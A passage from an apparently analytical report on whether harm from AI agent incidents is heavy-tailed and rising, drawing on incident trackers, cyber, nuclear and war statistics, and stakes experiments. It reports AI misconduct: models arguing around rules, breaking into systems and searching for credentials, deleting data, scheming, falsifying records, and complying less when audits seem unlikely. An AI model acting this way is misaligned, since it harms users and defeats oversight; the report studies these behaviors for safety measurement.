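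A count can still be informative when harm is heavy-tailed, as long as the mix of incident sizes stays the same. If a fix prevents half of all incidents regardless of size, it halves both expected harm and the expected number of losses above any threshold. Actual harm may still vary widely from year to year, so the count can be a better guide to progress than a single year's total harm.

But improvements may be uneven, because developers get more practice with common, minor failures than with rare, severe ones. If a developer prevents 90 percent of the incidents below $53,400 in the example with α at 1.1, and none of the larger ones, the count falls by about 90 percent but expected harm falls by only 42 percent.

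Small incidents can also be early signs of large ones if they share a cause. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the behavior behind its 2026 break-ins. Claude Fable 5 had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. Counting such cases would be useful if models with more of them were also more likely to cause a severe incident.

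Anthropic's data give little support for that. Anthropic measured two milder behaviors late in the training of three models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model noticed a rule and then argued its way around it. The other was reckless, dishonest or risky behavior that the model excused because a website or program was simulated. Anthropic measured this second behavior only in certain computer tasks.

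| Model | Mild biased reasoning | Risky acts excused as simulated | Severely harmful action in the recreated hacking exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 0.14% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.21% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 0.022% | 33% |

Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of mild biased reasoning and by far the highest rate of severely harmful actions. Its rate of severely harmful actions was 0.65 percent early in training but had fallen below Opus 5's by the end. The models trained on different mixes of tasks, so the comparison is rough, and Anthropic says it is unclear how closely the mild and severe behaviors are related. A developer that wants to use minor incidents as a warning therefore has to check first that they predict major ones.

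## Do records of AI incidents show that severity is rising?

Public records do not show whether the average AI incident is becoming more harmful. Most trackers count incidents without measuring harm, and those that score severity have found only partial or uncertain trends. The number of recorded incidents is rising each year, though the number per unit of use is probably falling. The largest losses seem to be growing, but the evidence is a handful of selected cases.

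### Incidents per unit of use

Trout and colleagues wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Nobody records AI failures and AI use that consistently, so they built one index of incidents and one of usage from public data for 2023 to 2025. The incident index averages four series:

- reports about generative AI in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news stories
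- OpenAI's figures on user complaints, content it moderated and child-abuse material it reported
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and child-abuse material it reported
- lawsuits over generative AI, of which they found 173

The usage index averages five series: Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on access to models. Spending counts double because the other four mostly reflect consumer use. To make the series comparable, Trout and colleagues scaled each one to its 2023 level before averaging.

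| | Level in 2025 (2023 = 1) | Range when any one series is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Incident index | 3.8 | 2.5 to 5.9 |
| Usage index | 19.3 | 15.1 to 33.6 |
| Incidents per unit of use | 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.31 |

They also tried leaving out two series at a time. Incidents per unit of use fell in 44 of the 45 combinations. The exception relied entirely on the two companies' own figures, which are mostly missing for 2023.

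So no single series produced the decline, but this kind of test can't detect a bias that most of the series share. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents, because failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. Missed incidents would account for the whole decline only if the share recorded had fallen to about a fifth of its 2023 level. That would be a large drop for two years, but the data can't rule it out.

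The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so moderation per message fell by only about 12 percent. Part of the growth in moderation may come from better detection. Company policy also affects the figures. Trout and colleagues excluded one bulk removal of shared ChatGPT links that would have made up over 80 percent of the moderation OpenAI started itself in 2024.

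The index does not measure severity. It mixes harm that happened, harm that companies prevented and harm that plaintiffs allege. Trout and colleagues point out that the decline does not show how losses are distributed.

### The largest losses

They also claim that the most harmful incidents are getting worse. They start with the refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, which they date to 2022. For 2025, they cite a lawsuit in which Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that Google's AI search feature made false claims that cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They also point to a growing number of wrongful-death suits, which they think could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

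These examples are illustrations, not the largest loss from each year, and choosing others would give a different trend. The public databases also include the 2016 death of a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, and a 2018 incident in which an Australian telecom company's bot sent out technicians by mistake, allegedly at a cost of millions. Neither system was a modern language model. But a Belgian man's suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot was on record by 2023, so deaths linked to chatbots predate the recent wave of lawsuits.

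The size of a settlement is also a poor measure of harm. Trout and colleagues expect large settlements partly because the defendants are rich. The largest loss on record tends to grow as incidents become more common, even if severity stays the same.

The examples are even weaker evidence about permissions. The airline's chatbot, Google's search feature and the chatbots in most of the death cases did harm through what they told people, which took no permission to spend money or delete data. The case in which Replit's agent deleted a database fits the argument about agents better, but a single case can't show a trend. Trout and colleagues also cite the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos models, which is evidence of potential harm rather than of harm in past incidents.

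### What changes with autonomy

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents involving deployed agents, defined broadly enough to include many chatbots. They searched 3,754 records in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar public repository, for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. After reading the source reports, they excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual failure, or no failure in the agent's dealings with people.

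They checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in total.

They coded an incident as low autonomy if a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and as high autonomy if the agent acted by itself between points of human involvement. By that standard, 453 incidents were low autonomy and 242 were high. They also sorted the failures into 12 overlapping kinds. All 12 occurred at both levels of autonomy, but in different forms:

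| Kind of failure | Example at low autonomy | Example at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the request | An image tool asked for a more professional headshot lightened an Asian student's skin | An agent asked to find cheap eggs bought a dozen for about $31 |
| An error nobody notices in time | A consulting firm's report to the Australian government cited invented research | An agent's faulty access check went into more than 170 apps, one of which exposed 18,697 user records |
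| No effective repair | A chatbot's false accusations against a journalist returned three days after their removal | A coding agent deleted everything on a user's drive, and recovery largely failed |

Wang and colleagues did not score severity. Their closest measure was the share of failures that people could see but had no chance to stop, which made up 22 percent of high-autonomy incidents and 1 percent of low-autonomy ones. The gap was much smaller for failures that nobody could effectively repair, at 8 and 5 percent.

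Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences, because the counts reflect what journalists and the public reported. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems. Some of the gravest outcomes involved low autonomy, including a 14-year-old's suicide after ten months of attachment to a companion chatbot, while the high-autonomy cases include the $31 egg purchase. More autonomy can leave people less able to stop or undo an action, but the harm depends on what the action was.

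The two repositories can't show whether severity is rising, because neither records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it had taken since a person was last involved, or whether anyone could undo the result.

### Trackers that score severity

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* has the broadest severity scores. A language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database and rates each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in separate categories such as physical, financial and privacy harm. Most ratings are low. In the June 2026 data that Giudici and colleagues analyzed, 1,166 of 1,498 incidents scored 1 for direct financial harm, and only 10 scored 5.

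According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the number of incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. But the total number of incidents also grew, from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures quoted in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, the share of incidents that were severe in this sense rose by at most 28 percent in 2024, and the rest of the increase in severe incidents came from growth in the total.

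Severity has also risen over seven years in one category, toxic and malicious content, where the tracker's "negligible" ratings have become rarer each year. That rise may be due more to people misusing AI than to AI agents. Tools that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of incidents that people caused deliberately rose every year from 2021 to 2025. More deepfake scams could raise average severity even if agents' own mistakes did no more damage than before. The tracker's published findings don't include a trend in overall severity.

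The severity ratings are rough. For its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the MIT team had two experts independently rate ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models' ratings agreed with the experts' final joint ratings at least that well, but 0.31 is weak agreement. The team plans to re-rate the whole database with a newer model, so the same model should at least have rated the incidents from every year.

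*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared a plain count of self-driving car incidents with a count that gave severe incidents more weight. The plain count was flat, while the weighted count rose slightly, with a p-value of 0.078, meaning that chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about 8 percent of the time. This is the most direct test of whether severity is rising, but it rests on very few serious cases. About 96 percent of the incidents were negligible or minor, and only three were "substantial", each with a weight of 10.

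The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes incidents, serious incidents and disasters in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). But its public monitor doesn't score severity. Each entry has only an AI-generated label of "incident" or "hazard" (a danger that has not yet caused harm). A single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), covers a study of nearly 700 cases.

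*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations and agent sessions posted on X for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers did not want) and related behavior. It found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Growing interest therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole increase, although growing use of agents might.

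Shaffer Shane and colleagues scored each report out of nine and kept those with at least five. The score reflects how clearly a report showed scheming or related behavior, not how much harm resulted. Many of the incidents caused real harm, such as lost files, but none was catastrophic.

The Loss of Control Observatory, which also monitors X, found more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. It warned that deception and misalignment were getting worse, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). But an agent can lie elaborately without doing the user much harm. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* likewise grades cases by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it hid. Such scores may be useful warnings, but they can rise without any increase in harm.

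### How reporting distorts the picture

A rising count of AI incidents can come from more reporting, more use, or more harm per use. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these causes for chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries from the United States for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general stories left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

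They then estimated the true scale from usage surveys and OpenAI's figures. Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds, while their share fell from 60 to 33 percent. These estimates assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. They also count every bad response equally, so they don't measure whether the consequences became more serious.

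News coverage favors dramatic events, especially those reported in English, over slow or widespread harm. This makes the average recorded incident more severe than the average real one. The bias would create a trend only if it changed over time. Suppose that each year brings 1,000 incidents costing $100 and 10 costing $100,000, and that journalists report all of the large ones. If they cover 10 percent of the small ones in the first year and 2 percent in the second, the average recorded loss rises from about $9,200 to $33,400, even though the true average is about $1,100 in both years.

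Concealment can have the opposite effect. Companies have reason to hide embarrassing failures, and they may try hardest to hide the most expensive ones. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyze reports that developers keep to themselves.

New laws will only partly improve these records. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving certain systems, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it does not require authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few leading developers and the most severe kinds of event, also without public disclosure.

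Even the number of incidents depends on how researchers handle duplicates. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which combined three databases into 1,901 incidents, kept records separate when it was unclear whether they described the same event. This avoids merging separate incidents but leaves some duplicates, probably most often of heavily covered events.

Incident trackers also lack a common unit for harm. MIT avoids needing one by rating each category of harm separately, but its ratings can't show whether a year with more financial harm and fewer privacy breaches was worse overall. Ratings within a category can't be meaningfully summed either, because the step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

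### Telling the explanations apart

More use, higher severity and changes in reporting should leave different patterns in the data. If large incidents always reach the records, each change would have these effects on its own:

| Change | Recorded incidents per unit of use | Share of recorded incidents that are large | Large incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| More use | Same | Same | Same |
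| Lower rate of misbehavior | Down | Same | Down |
| Higher severity | Same | Up | Up |
| More reporting of small incidents | Up | Down | Same |
| Less reporting of small incidents | Down | Up | Same |

Trout and colleagues found fewer incidents per unit of use and larger losses in the worst incidents. This could mean that misbehavior is becoming rarer but more severe, or that use is growing and journalists are losing interest in minor failures. A rise in large incidents per unit of use would favor the first explanation, but none of these trackers publishes that figure for agents.

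To calculate consequence per action, researchers would need complete reports of all incidents above a fixed size, along with the number of actions that comparable agents took. Each report would have to give the agent's permissions and autonomy, and the loss that remained after recovery, in dollars, records or injuries. Without details of permissions and autonomy, researchers couldn't tell whether a real rise in severity came from agents gaining more of both or from other uses of AI, such as deepfakes or companion chatbots. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that trends across many incidents are hard to study without a common system for classifying and reporting them.

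Insurance claims are a promising source because companies must disclose a loss to be compensated for it. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database that would combine insurers' private data with public reports. They model it on a project in which American malpractice insurers and anesthesiologists pooled closed claims. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56 percent in the 1970s to 32 percent in the 1990s, yet the average payment per paid claim rose. Someone tracking only payments would have concluded that anesthesia accidents were getting worse.

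## Is there good reason to think that harm from AI agents is heavy-tailed?

There is good reason to expect harm from AI agents to be heavy-tailed, but the evidence is indirect, because nobody appears to have fitted a severity distribution to real losses from agents. Trout and colleagues warn only that losses could become heavy-tailed. Giudici and colleagues used ordered grades of severity. A tail exponent can't be estimated from these because nobody knows how much worse each grade is than the last. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, checks its severity scale against cyber and software losses and does not estimate how often agents cause real claims.

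The closest thing to a fitted distribution of losses is one for the severity of wrong answers. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked 21 openly available language models 10,000 questions each and had other models grade the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention). An exponential distribution fitted best for only four of the 21 models, and a pure power law for none. A scale that stops at 4 can't show whether losses have a heavy tail. If each extra grade meant ten times the loss, an exponential distribution of grades would imply a Pareto distribution of losses, which is heavy-tailed, but no one has measured how losses change with grade.

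The case for a heavy tail therefore rests on how large losses come about, and on other kinds of harm with longer records.

### How heavy tails arise

Organizations differ so much in size that the same mistake can cost one of them thousands of times as much as another. Company sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, a Pareto distribution with α near 1. If an agent's mistake destroyed the same share of any company it worked for, losses would have that exponent too.

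Losses can even grow faster than the organization. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, compared thefts of personal records at 269 universities and 105 listed companies. The largest thefts grew roughly as S^1.3, where S is the number of people in the organization. If a loss is c × S^1.3 and S has a tail exponent of 1, then

P(loss > x) = P(S > (x/c)^(1/1.3)), which is proportional to x^(−0.77)

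This is close to the exponent of 0.7 that Maillart and Sornette measured directly. For agents, however, an organization's size matters only to the extent that the agents' permissions grow with it. A bank with a trillion dollars can limit an agent to an account that holds $2,000.

A second route to a heavy tail is spread from one system to the next. Suppose each compromised system leads to r more on average. If r is below 1, the expected total is

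1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

That is 2 systems when r is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The totals also become more unequal as r approaches 1. Many break-ins still stop at the first system, but a few reach thousands. When r is exactly 1, the chance of reaching more than n systems falls roughly as n^(−1/2), which is a Pareto tail with α = 0.5.

Nagaraj and Lee model contagion among agents in a similar way and find a threshold that depends on how the agents are connected. Their inputs are illustrative, so the model can't show which side of the threshold real groups of agents are on. Maillart and Sornette found that once thieves were inside the organizations they studied, they were about as likely to take many records as few, which is indirect evidence that internal barriers were weak. The agents that broke into Hugging Face likewise ran code on dozens of its servers.

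Damage can also compound until someone notices it. Let damage start at m and grow at a constant rate g, and let d be the constant chance per hour that someone notices and stops it. After t hours the damage is m × e^(gt), and the chance that nobody has noticed is e^(−dt). Combining the two gives

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^(d/g)

If damage grows exponentially at rate g until staff notice it, and they notice at a constant rate d, losses follow a Pareto distribution with α equal to d/g. Faster growth and slower detection therefore both make the tail heavier. If damage doubles every hour, g is 0.69. When staff take an hour on average to notice, α is 1.44. When they take two hours, α is 0.72, and the average loss is infinite unless something caps it.

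The result depends on damage compounding. If damage instead grows by a fixed amount each hour, the same assumptions give an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. A loss can be fast without compounding, as Knight Capital's may have been at an average of $10 million a minute. An agent's error is more likely to compound if other programs copy its false records or other agents build on its wrong assumption. Large damage may also be easier to spot, which would raise d as the loss grows and thin the tail. But large damage can still go unnoticed, as in the attack on the retailer TJX, which went on for several years and probably exposed more than 90 million records.

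### Cyber losses

Cyberattacks are the closest comparison, since agents act through the same computers and networks. Maillart and Sornette studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal records, mostly in the United States, from 2000 to November 2008. They fitted a power law to the incidents with at least 70,000 records, choosing the exponent α that made the observed data most probable (maximum likelihood). They estimated α at 0.7 ± 0.1.

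The number of incidents grew explosively until July 2006 and then leveled off, but the distribution of their sizes stayed the same. Maillart and Sornette also found no clear difference in this distribution between businesses, schools, governments and medical institutions. With α at 0.7, doubling the number of incidents typically multiplies the total number of stolen records by about 2.7, because the largest incident tends to be larger when there are more of them.

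A much newer estimate is almost identical. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to sort cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They found more than 150 events that hit at least two organizations, and measured each by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims they had from that year. They report an exponent of 1.74 for the probability density, which corresponds to an α of 0.74. At that value, an event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer.

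Henderson and colleagues extrapolate that an event 100 times the size of the MOVEit breach, the largest in their data, would occur about once every 206 years and cost up to $200 billion. The 206-year estimate has a standard deviation of 621 years, so it is little more than a guess.

Neither study measured financial losses. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as breaches get larger, which would make the tail of dollar losses thinner. For example, if cost grew in proportion to the number of records raised to the power 0.7, an α of 0.7 for records would become 1 for dollars. Direct data on costs are scarce. *Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance* (2023) had known losses for only 3,978 of 84,373 incidents. Most of those losses were moderately small and a few were substantial.

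The cyber data are a good guide to harm from agents that attackers hijack, or that break into systems themselves as in the 2026 tests. They are a weaker guide to accidents, because an intruder looks for the most valuable target, while an agent that deletes the wrong database has usually come across it by chance.

### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear power shows that accidents can become rarer while a few of them account for most of the cost. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimates the cost of 174 accidents since 1946 in 2013 dollars, including cleanup, lost output and $6 million for each death. The rate of accidents costing at least $20 million fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and settled at 2 or 3 a year per 1,000 reactors.

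The median cost of accidents above $20 million also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterward. But the tail of the cost distribution grew heavier. It fell off exponentially before 1980 and fit a Pareto distribution with α of about 0.55 afterward. The 2011 Fukushima disaster alone accounts for nearly 60 percent of the total cost of all 174 accidents. Up to 2010, the accident rate and median cost alone would have suggested steady progress.

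Wheatley and colleagues suggest that safety reforms after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 reduced the number of moderate accidents, while extreme ones became more frequent. The evidence for a decrease in moderate accidents is stronger than the evidence for an increase in extreme ones, because only 59 accidents above the threshold came after 1980 and only a handful were extreme. Preventing moderate accidents makes the tail look heavier even if disasters are as common as before. More complete reporting of small accidents would also lower the median.

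The four largest releases of radiation were much larger than even a Pareto tail fitted to the smaller ones would predict. Wheatley and colleagues call such events dragon kings and think they occur when failures cascade beyond anyone's control. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes that the costliest nuclear accidents are dragon kings too, although the tests are weak because there are so few events. If agent failures can cascade in the same way, estimates of the worst incidents based on ordinary ones will be too low.

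Most agents control nothing as dangerous as a reactor core, so the exponent of 0.55 is weak evidence about the harm they could cause. Reactor safety work is a more useful parallel, because fixes to agents that run infrastructure could also prevent the common failures but not the rare, severe ones.

### Has war declined?

The debate over whether war has declined is the closest precedent for the argument about agents, because both depend on whether a quiet period shows that the danger has fallen. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over the long run, citing as part of his evidence that wars now kill a smaller share of the world's population.

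In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) replied that averages over a few decades mean little when a handful of wars cause most of the deaths. They compiled 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. For the 331 that killed more than 25,000, their estimate corresponds to an α of about 0.67. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths began 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts start at random at that rate, a 60-year period has about a 52 percent chance of containing none.

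Taleb had criticized the book in an earlier essay. Pinker replied in *Fooled by Belligerence* that the book's chapter on major war opens with 21 pages on how historians read too much into trends, followed by about a dozen on the thick tail of war sizes. The two sides agree more about the tail than about what follows from it. Cirillo and Taleb write that the data neither support nor contradict a structural change. Spagat, who has written with Pinker on the subject, adds that much of the book would hold up without the claim about war, since it covers other kinds of violence.

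Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested how surprising the recent peace is, using data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The larger wars had an α of about 0.53. Clauset called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

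Clauset then simulated histories in which the danger of war never changed, by keeping the dates of the 95 wars and drawing their sizes at random from the record. In 62 percent of these histories, at least one stretch of 64 years, anywhere in the record, had five or fewer large wars. For one fixed stretch, the chance is about 15 percent by a rough calculation from the average rate, which is still too high to rule out luck.

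The recent pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years before it became statistically distinguishable from chance. Even with no large wars after 2003, this would take only a few decades less. Clauset's result is compatible with some change, though not a dramatic one. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) reports a related objection from Spagat and Pinker, that researchers should not conclude that violence stayed the same without comparing the periods just before and after the Second World War.

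Other methods find a change. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) describes an analysis of 95 major interstate wars that found a shift in battle deaths, most likely around 1950. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds a decline only after dividing deaths by world population. Clauset objects to dividing by population because there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to it, and dividing by a rising number nearly always produces a decline. For agents, dividing harm by the number of actions is easier to defend, since every action is a chance to misbehave.

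People have mistaken a lull for progress before. *Forecasting* quotes a nineteenth-century writer who took nearly forty years of peace as a sign that war was fading, but the two world wars came later.

Clauset's question also applies to agents. If incidents above $100 million used to occur once every two years, it would take about six years without one to show, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that they had become rarer. Unlike historians, developers can record billions of actions and rerun dangerous situations in tests. But models and their permissions change within months, so a six-year record would cover many different systems.

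### What a cap on losses changes

Estimates of α below 1 imply an infinite average, which is impossible for real harm. A war can't kill more people than are alive, and a company can't lose more money than exists. Cirillo and Taleb accept this and build the limit into their method. With L as the smallest loss they consider and H as the largest possible one, they replace each loss y with

φ(y) = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

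This leaves losses far below H almost unchanged and stretches those near H toward infinity. Fitting a heavy-tailed distribution to the stretched values and converting it back gives a finite average. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, after scaling to today's population, the estimated average was 36.9 million deaths, about twice the recorded average of 17.7 million. The recorded average is too low because the record contains so few of the very largest wars.

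When nobody knows the size of the cap, the assumed value matters a great deal. Raising the cap H from 7.2 billion people to 9 billion raises Cirillo and Taleb's average only to 40.4 million. The size of the worst possible nuclear accident is much less certain. Wheatley and colleagues put the expected cost of accidents at about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can be worse than Fukushima, and at about $5.5 billion if the limit is ten times higher. We can't tell from past accidents which figure is right.

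The economists Martin Weitzman and William Nordhaus disagreed over a similar point about climate change. Weitzman argued that if the tail of possible damage is heavy enough, and the harm from each further loss grows without limit as people approach ruin, the expected loss of welfare is infinite and outweighs everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. Nordhaus replied that the result needs both assumptions. With a thinner tail, or a limit on how bad ruin can be, the expected loss is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works. A forecast of average harm from agents could likewise depend more on the assumed worst case than on any incident so far.

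### Is it really a power law?

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, often fits large losses as well as a power law does. Henderson and colleagues found that the lognormal fitted their cyber data slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. They kept the power law because they wanted a worst-case estimate.

The choice hardly matters within the range of the data, but it matters enormously beyond it. Here are a Pareto distribution with α at 1.1 and a lognormal distribution that agree on the median loss and on the loss that 1 in 1,000 incidents exceeds:

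| | Pareto, α = 1.1 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $188 | $188 |
| Loss that 1 in 1,000 incidents exceeds | $53,400 | $53,400 |
| Average loss | $1,100 | $1,000 |
| Loss that 1 in a million incidents exceeds | $28 million | $1.1 million |
| Harm from events rarer than 1 in 1,000 | 53% | 10% |

Extreme disasters are far less likely under the lognormal, but in this example the most harmful 1 percent of incidents still cause about 31 percent of expected harm, compared with under 6 percent under an exponential distribution. Uncertainty about the exact distribution therefore weakens forecasts of unprecedented losses much more than it weakens the case against relying on incident counts.

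Small samples are a more serious problem. The standard error of an estimated α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of large events. With ten events and a true α of 1.1, estimates would commonly range from about 0.4, which implies an infinite average, to 1.8, which implies a fairly moderate tail. Wheatley and colleagues estimated α at 0.4, with a standard error of 0.19, for the five costliest nuclear accidents after 1980.

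Researchers also have to choose where the tail begins, and this choice can reverse a result. Wang found that larger models had heavier tails of severe errors when the cutoff was fitted separately to each model, but lighter tails when every model had the same fixed cutoff. Some estimates change little when data are removed. When Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to 10 percent of the conflicts above their threshold, α stayed below 1 in more than 99 percent of 100,000 trials.

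Selection also biases these comparisons, because researchers tend to study the tails of harms already known for their disasters, such as cyberattacks, reactor accidents and wars. Most office work that agents take over has no history of disasters. The comparisons show that heavy tails are plausible where agents can break into systems or run infrastructure, but they don't justify applying an exponent of 0.5 or 0.7 to agents in general.

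### Limits and reactions

People's reactions can stop a loss from growing. Henderson and colleagues note that during the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, companies that had not yet been hit shut down their computers as news of the victims spread. They think such reactions may make their own worst-case estimates too pessimistic. But this works only if people have time to react, and it would not have helped PocketOS, whose database disappeared in nine seconds.

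A limit on an agent's permissions cuts off the tail of the harm distribution even if nobody reacts in time. But a spending limit has to apply to total spending rather than to each payment. Any limit also has to cover the kind of harm in question, because a spending limit does not stop an agent from deleting a database.

Limits also differ between agents, so harm across the economy can be heavy-tailed even if every agent has a firm limit. A thousand agents limited to $2,000 each can lose at most $2 million in total, the same as one agent with a $2 million limit. An insurer covering all of them would still need to worry most about the agent with the $2 million limit.

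## Do rate and severity rise together, and do agents fail together?

Most experiments that vary the stakes find that AI models behave slightly better when more is at stake, but the improvement is too small to offset the greater harm. A single attack, however, can make an agent both more likely to misbehave and more destructive. Agents are also likely to fail together, since most run on a few companies' models.

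### Why multiplying averages can go wrong

The three-factor identity is exact when average severity means the average over misbehaviors that happen. Companies rarely have that figure. They are more likely to know how often a model misbehaves across all its work, and how much harm a mistake would do in a typical piece of that work. The product of those two averages can be badly wrong if the model misbehaves more often in some kinds of work than in others.

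Let R be the rate of misbehavior in one kind of work, and S the harm that a misbehavior would do there. Averaged over all actions,

average of (R × S) = average R × average S + covariance of R and S

The covariance is positive if misbehavior is more common where it does more harm, and negative if it is less common there.

Suppose an agent takes a million actions. Half are in low-stakes work, where a mistake costs $100, and half are in high-stakes work, where it costs $9,900. The average potential cost of a mistake across all actions is $5,000. The agent misbehaves once in every 10,000 actions, or 100 times in all.

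| Where misbehavior is concentrated | Low-stakes mistakes | High-stakes mistakes | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes work | 90 | 10 | $108,000 |
| Neither | 50 | 50 | $500,000 |
| High-stakes work | 10 | 90 | $892,000 |

Multiplying the averages gives $500,000 in every row. The true figure varies eightfold, although the number of incidents never changes.

Multiplying the average rate by the average severity can underestimate harm by much more than it can overestimate it. A negative covariance between the two can at most cancel the whole estimate, because harm can't fall below zero, but a positive one can make true harm many times larger than the estimate. If only 1 percent of the work is high-stakes, mistakes elsewhere do almost no harm, and every misbehavior falls in that 1 percent, true harm is about 100 times the product of the averages.

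Even a weak correlation between rate (R) and severity (S) can greatly increase expected harm when severity varies a lot. The covariance of R and S, divided by the product of their averages, equals their correlation times the product of their relative spreads (each standard deviation divided by its average). If the relative spread is 1 for the rate and 10 for severity, a correlation of 0.1 doubles expected harm compared with no correlation.

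### Do models take more care when more is at stake?

We can hope for a negative covariance because models may hesitate when the context makes clear that an action could kill someone or can't be undone, and because people may reserve sensitive work for the most reliable models.

*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the stakes of invented dilemmas in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and coding. Agents had three tools for following the rules and three for breaking them. In one dilemma, an agent finds that thieves have taken a large amount of data, and can either report the theft or falsify records to protect a $1.2 billion contract. Agents broke the rules in 70.3 percent of runs when lives or major losses were at stake, and in 88.2 percent when the stakes were only small fines or minor inconvenience.

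This negative link is weak, because the violation rate fell by only a fifth while the possible harm rose far more. If a violation cost $1,000 at low stakes and $1 million at high stakes, expected harm per run would still be about 800 times greater at high stakes. The dilemmas also pushed agents hard toward breaking the rules. The researchers set the stakes while generating the scenarios, so other details may have changed along with the stakes.

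*ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) asked 12 models for advice on professional dilemmas, changing the stakes but not the correct answer. The models scored 93.7 percent for appropriate advice at high stakes and 83.4 percent at low stakes. Part of this gap arises because the models tend to disclose more when a situation is serious, which helps only when disclosure is the right answer. Llama 3.1 70B scored 100 percent on medical honesty at high stakes and 8.8 percent at low stakes. But on medical confidentiality, where the right answer was to keep a secret, 10 of the 12 models did worse at high stakes, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5 to 30 percent.

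*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) found no such link in purchasing agents. Twelve models chose suppliers under an environmental rule that nearly doubled the price, and they obeyed about equally often whether the item was more or less critical to the company. Spelling out the stakes could even reduce compliance. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed a firmly worded rule that mentioned no penalty, but obeyed it only 34 percent of the time when the prompt added that audits were unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly what the company would save by breaking the rule.

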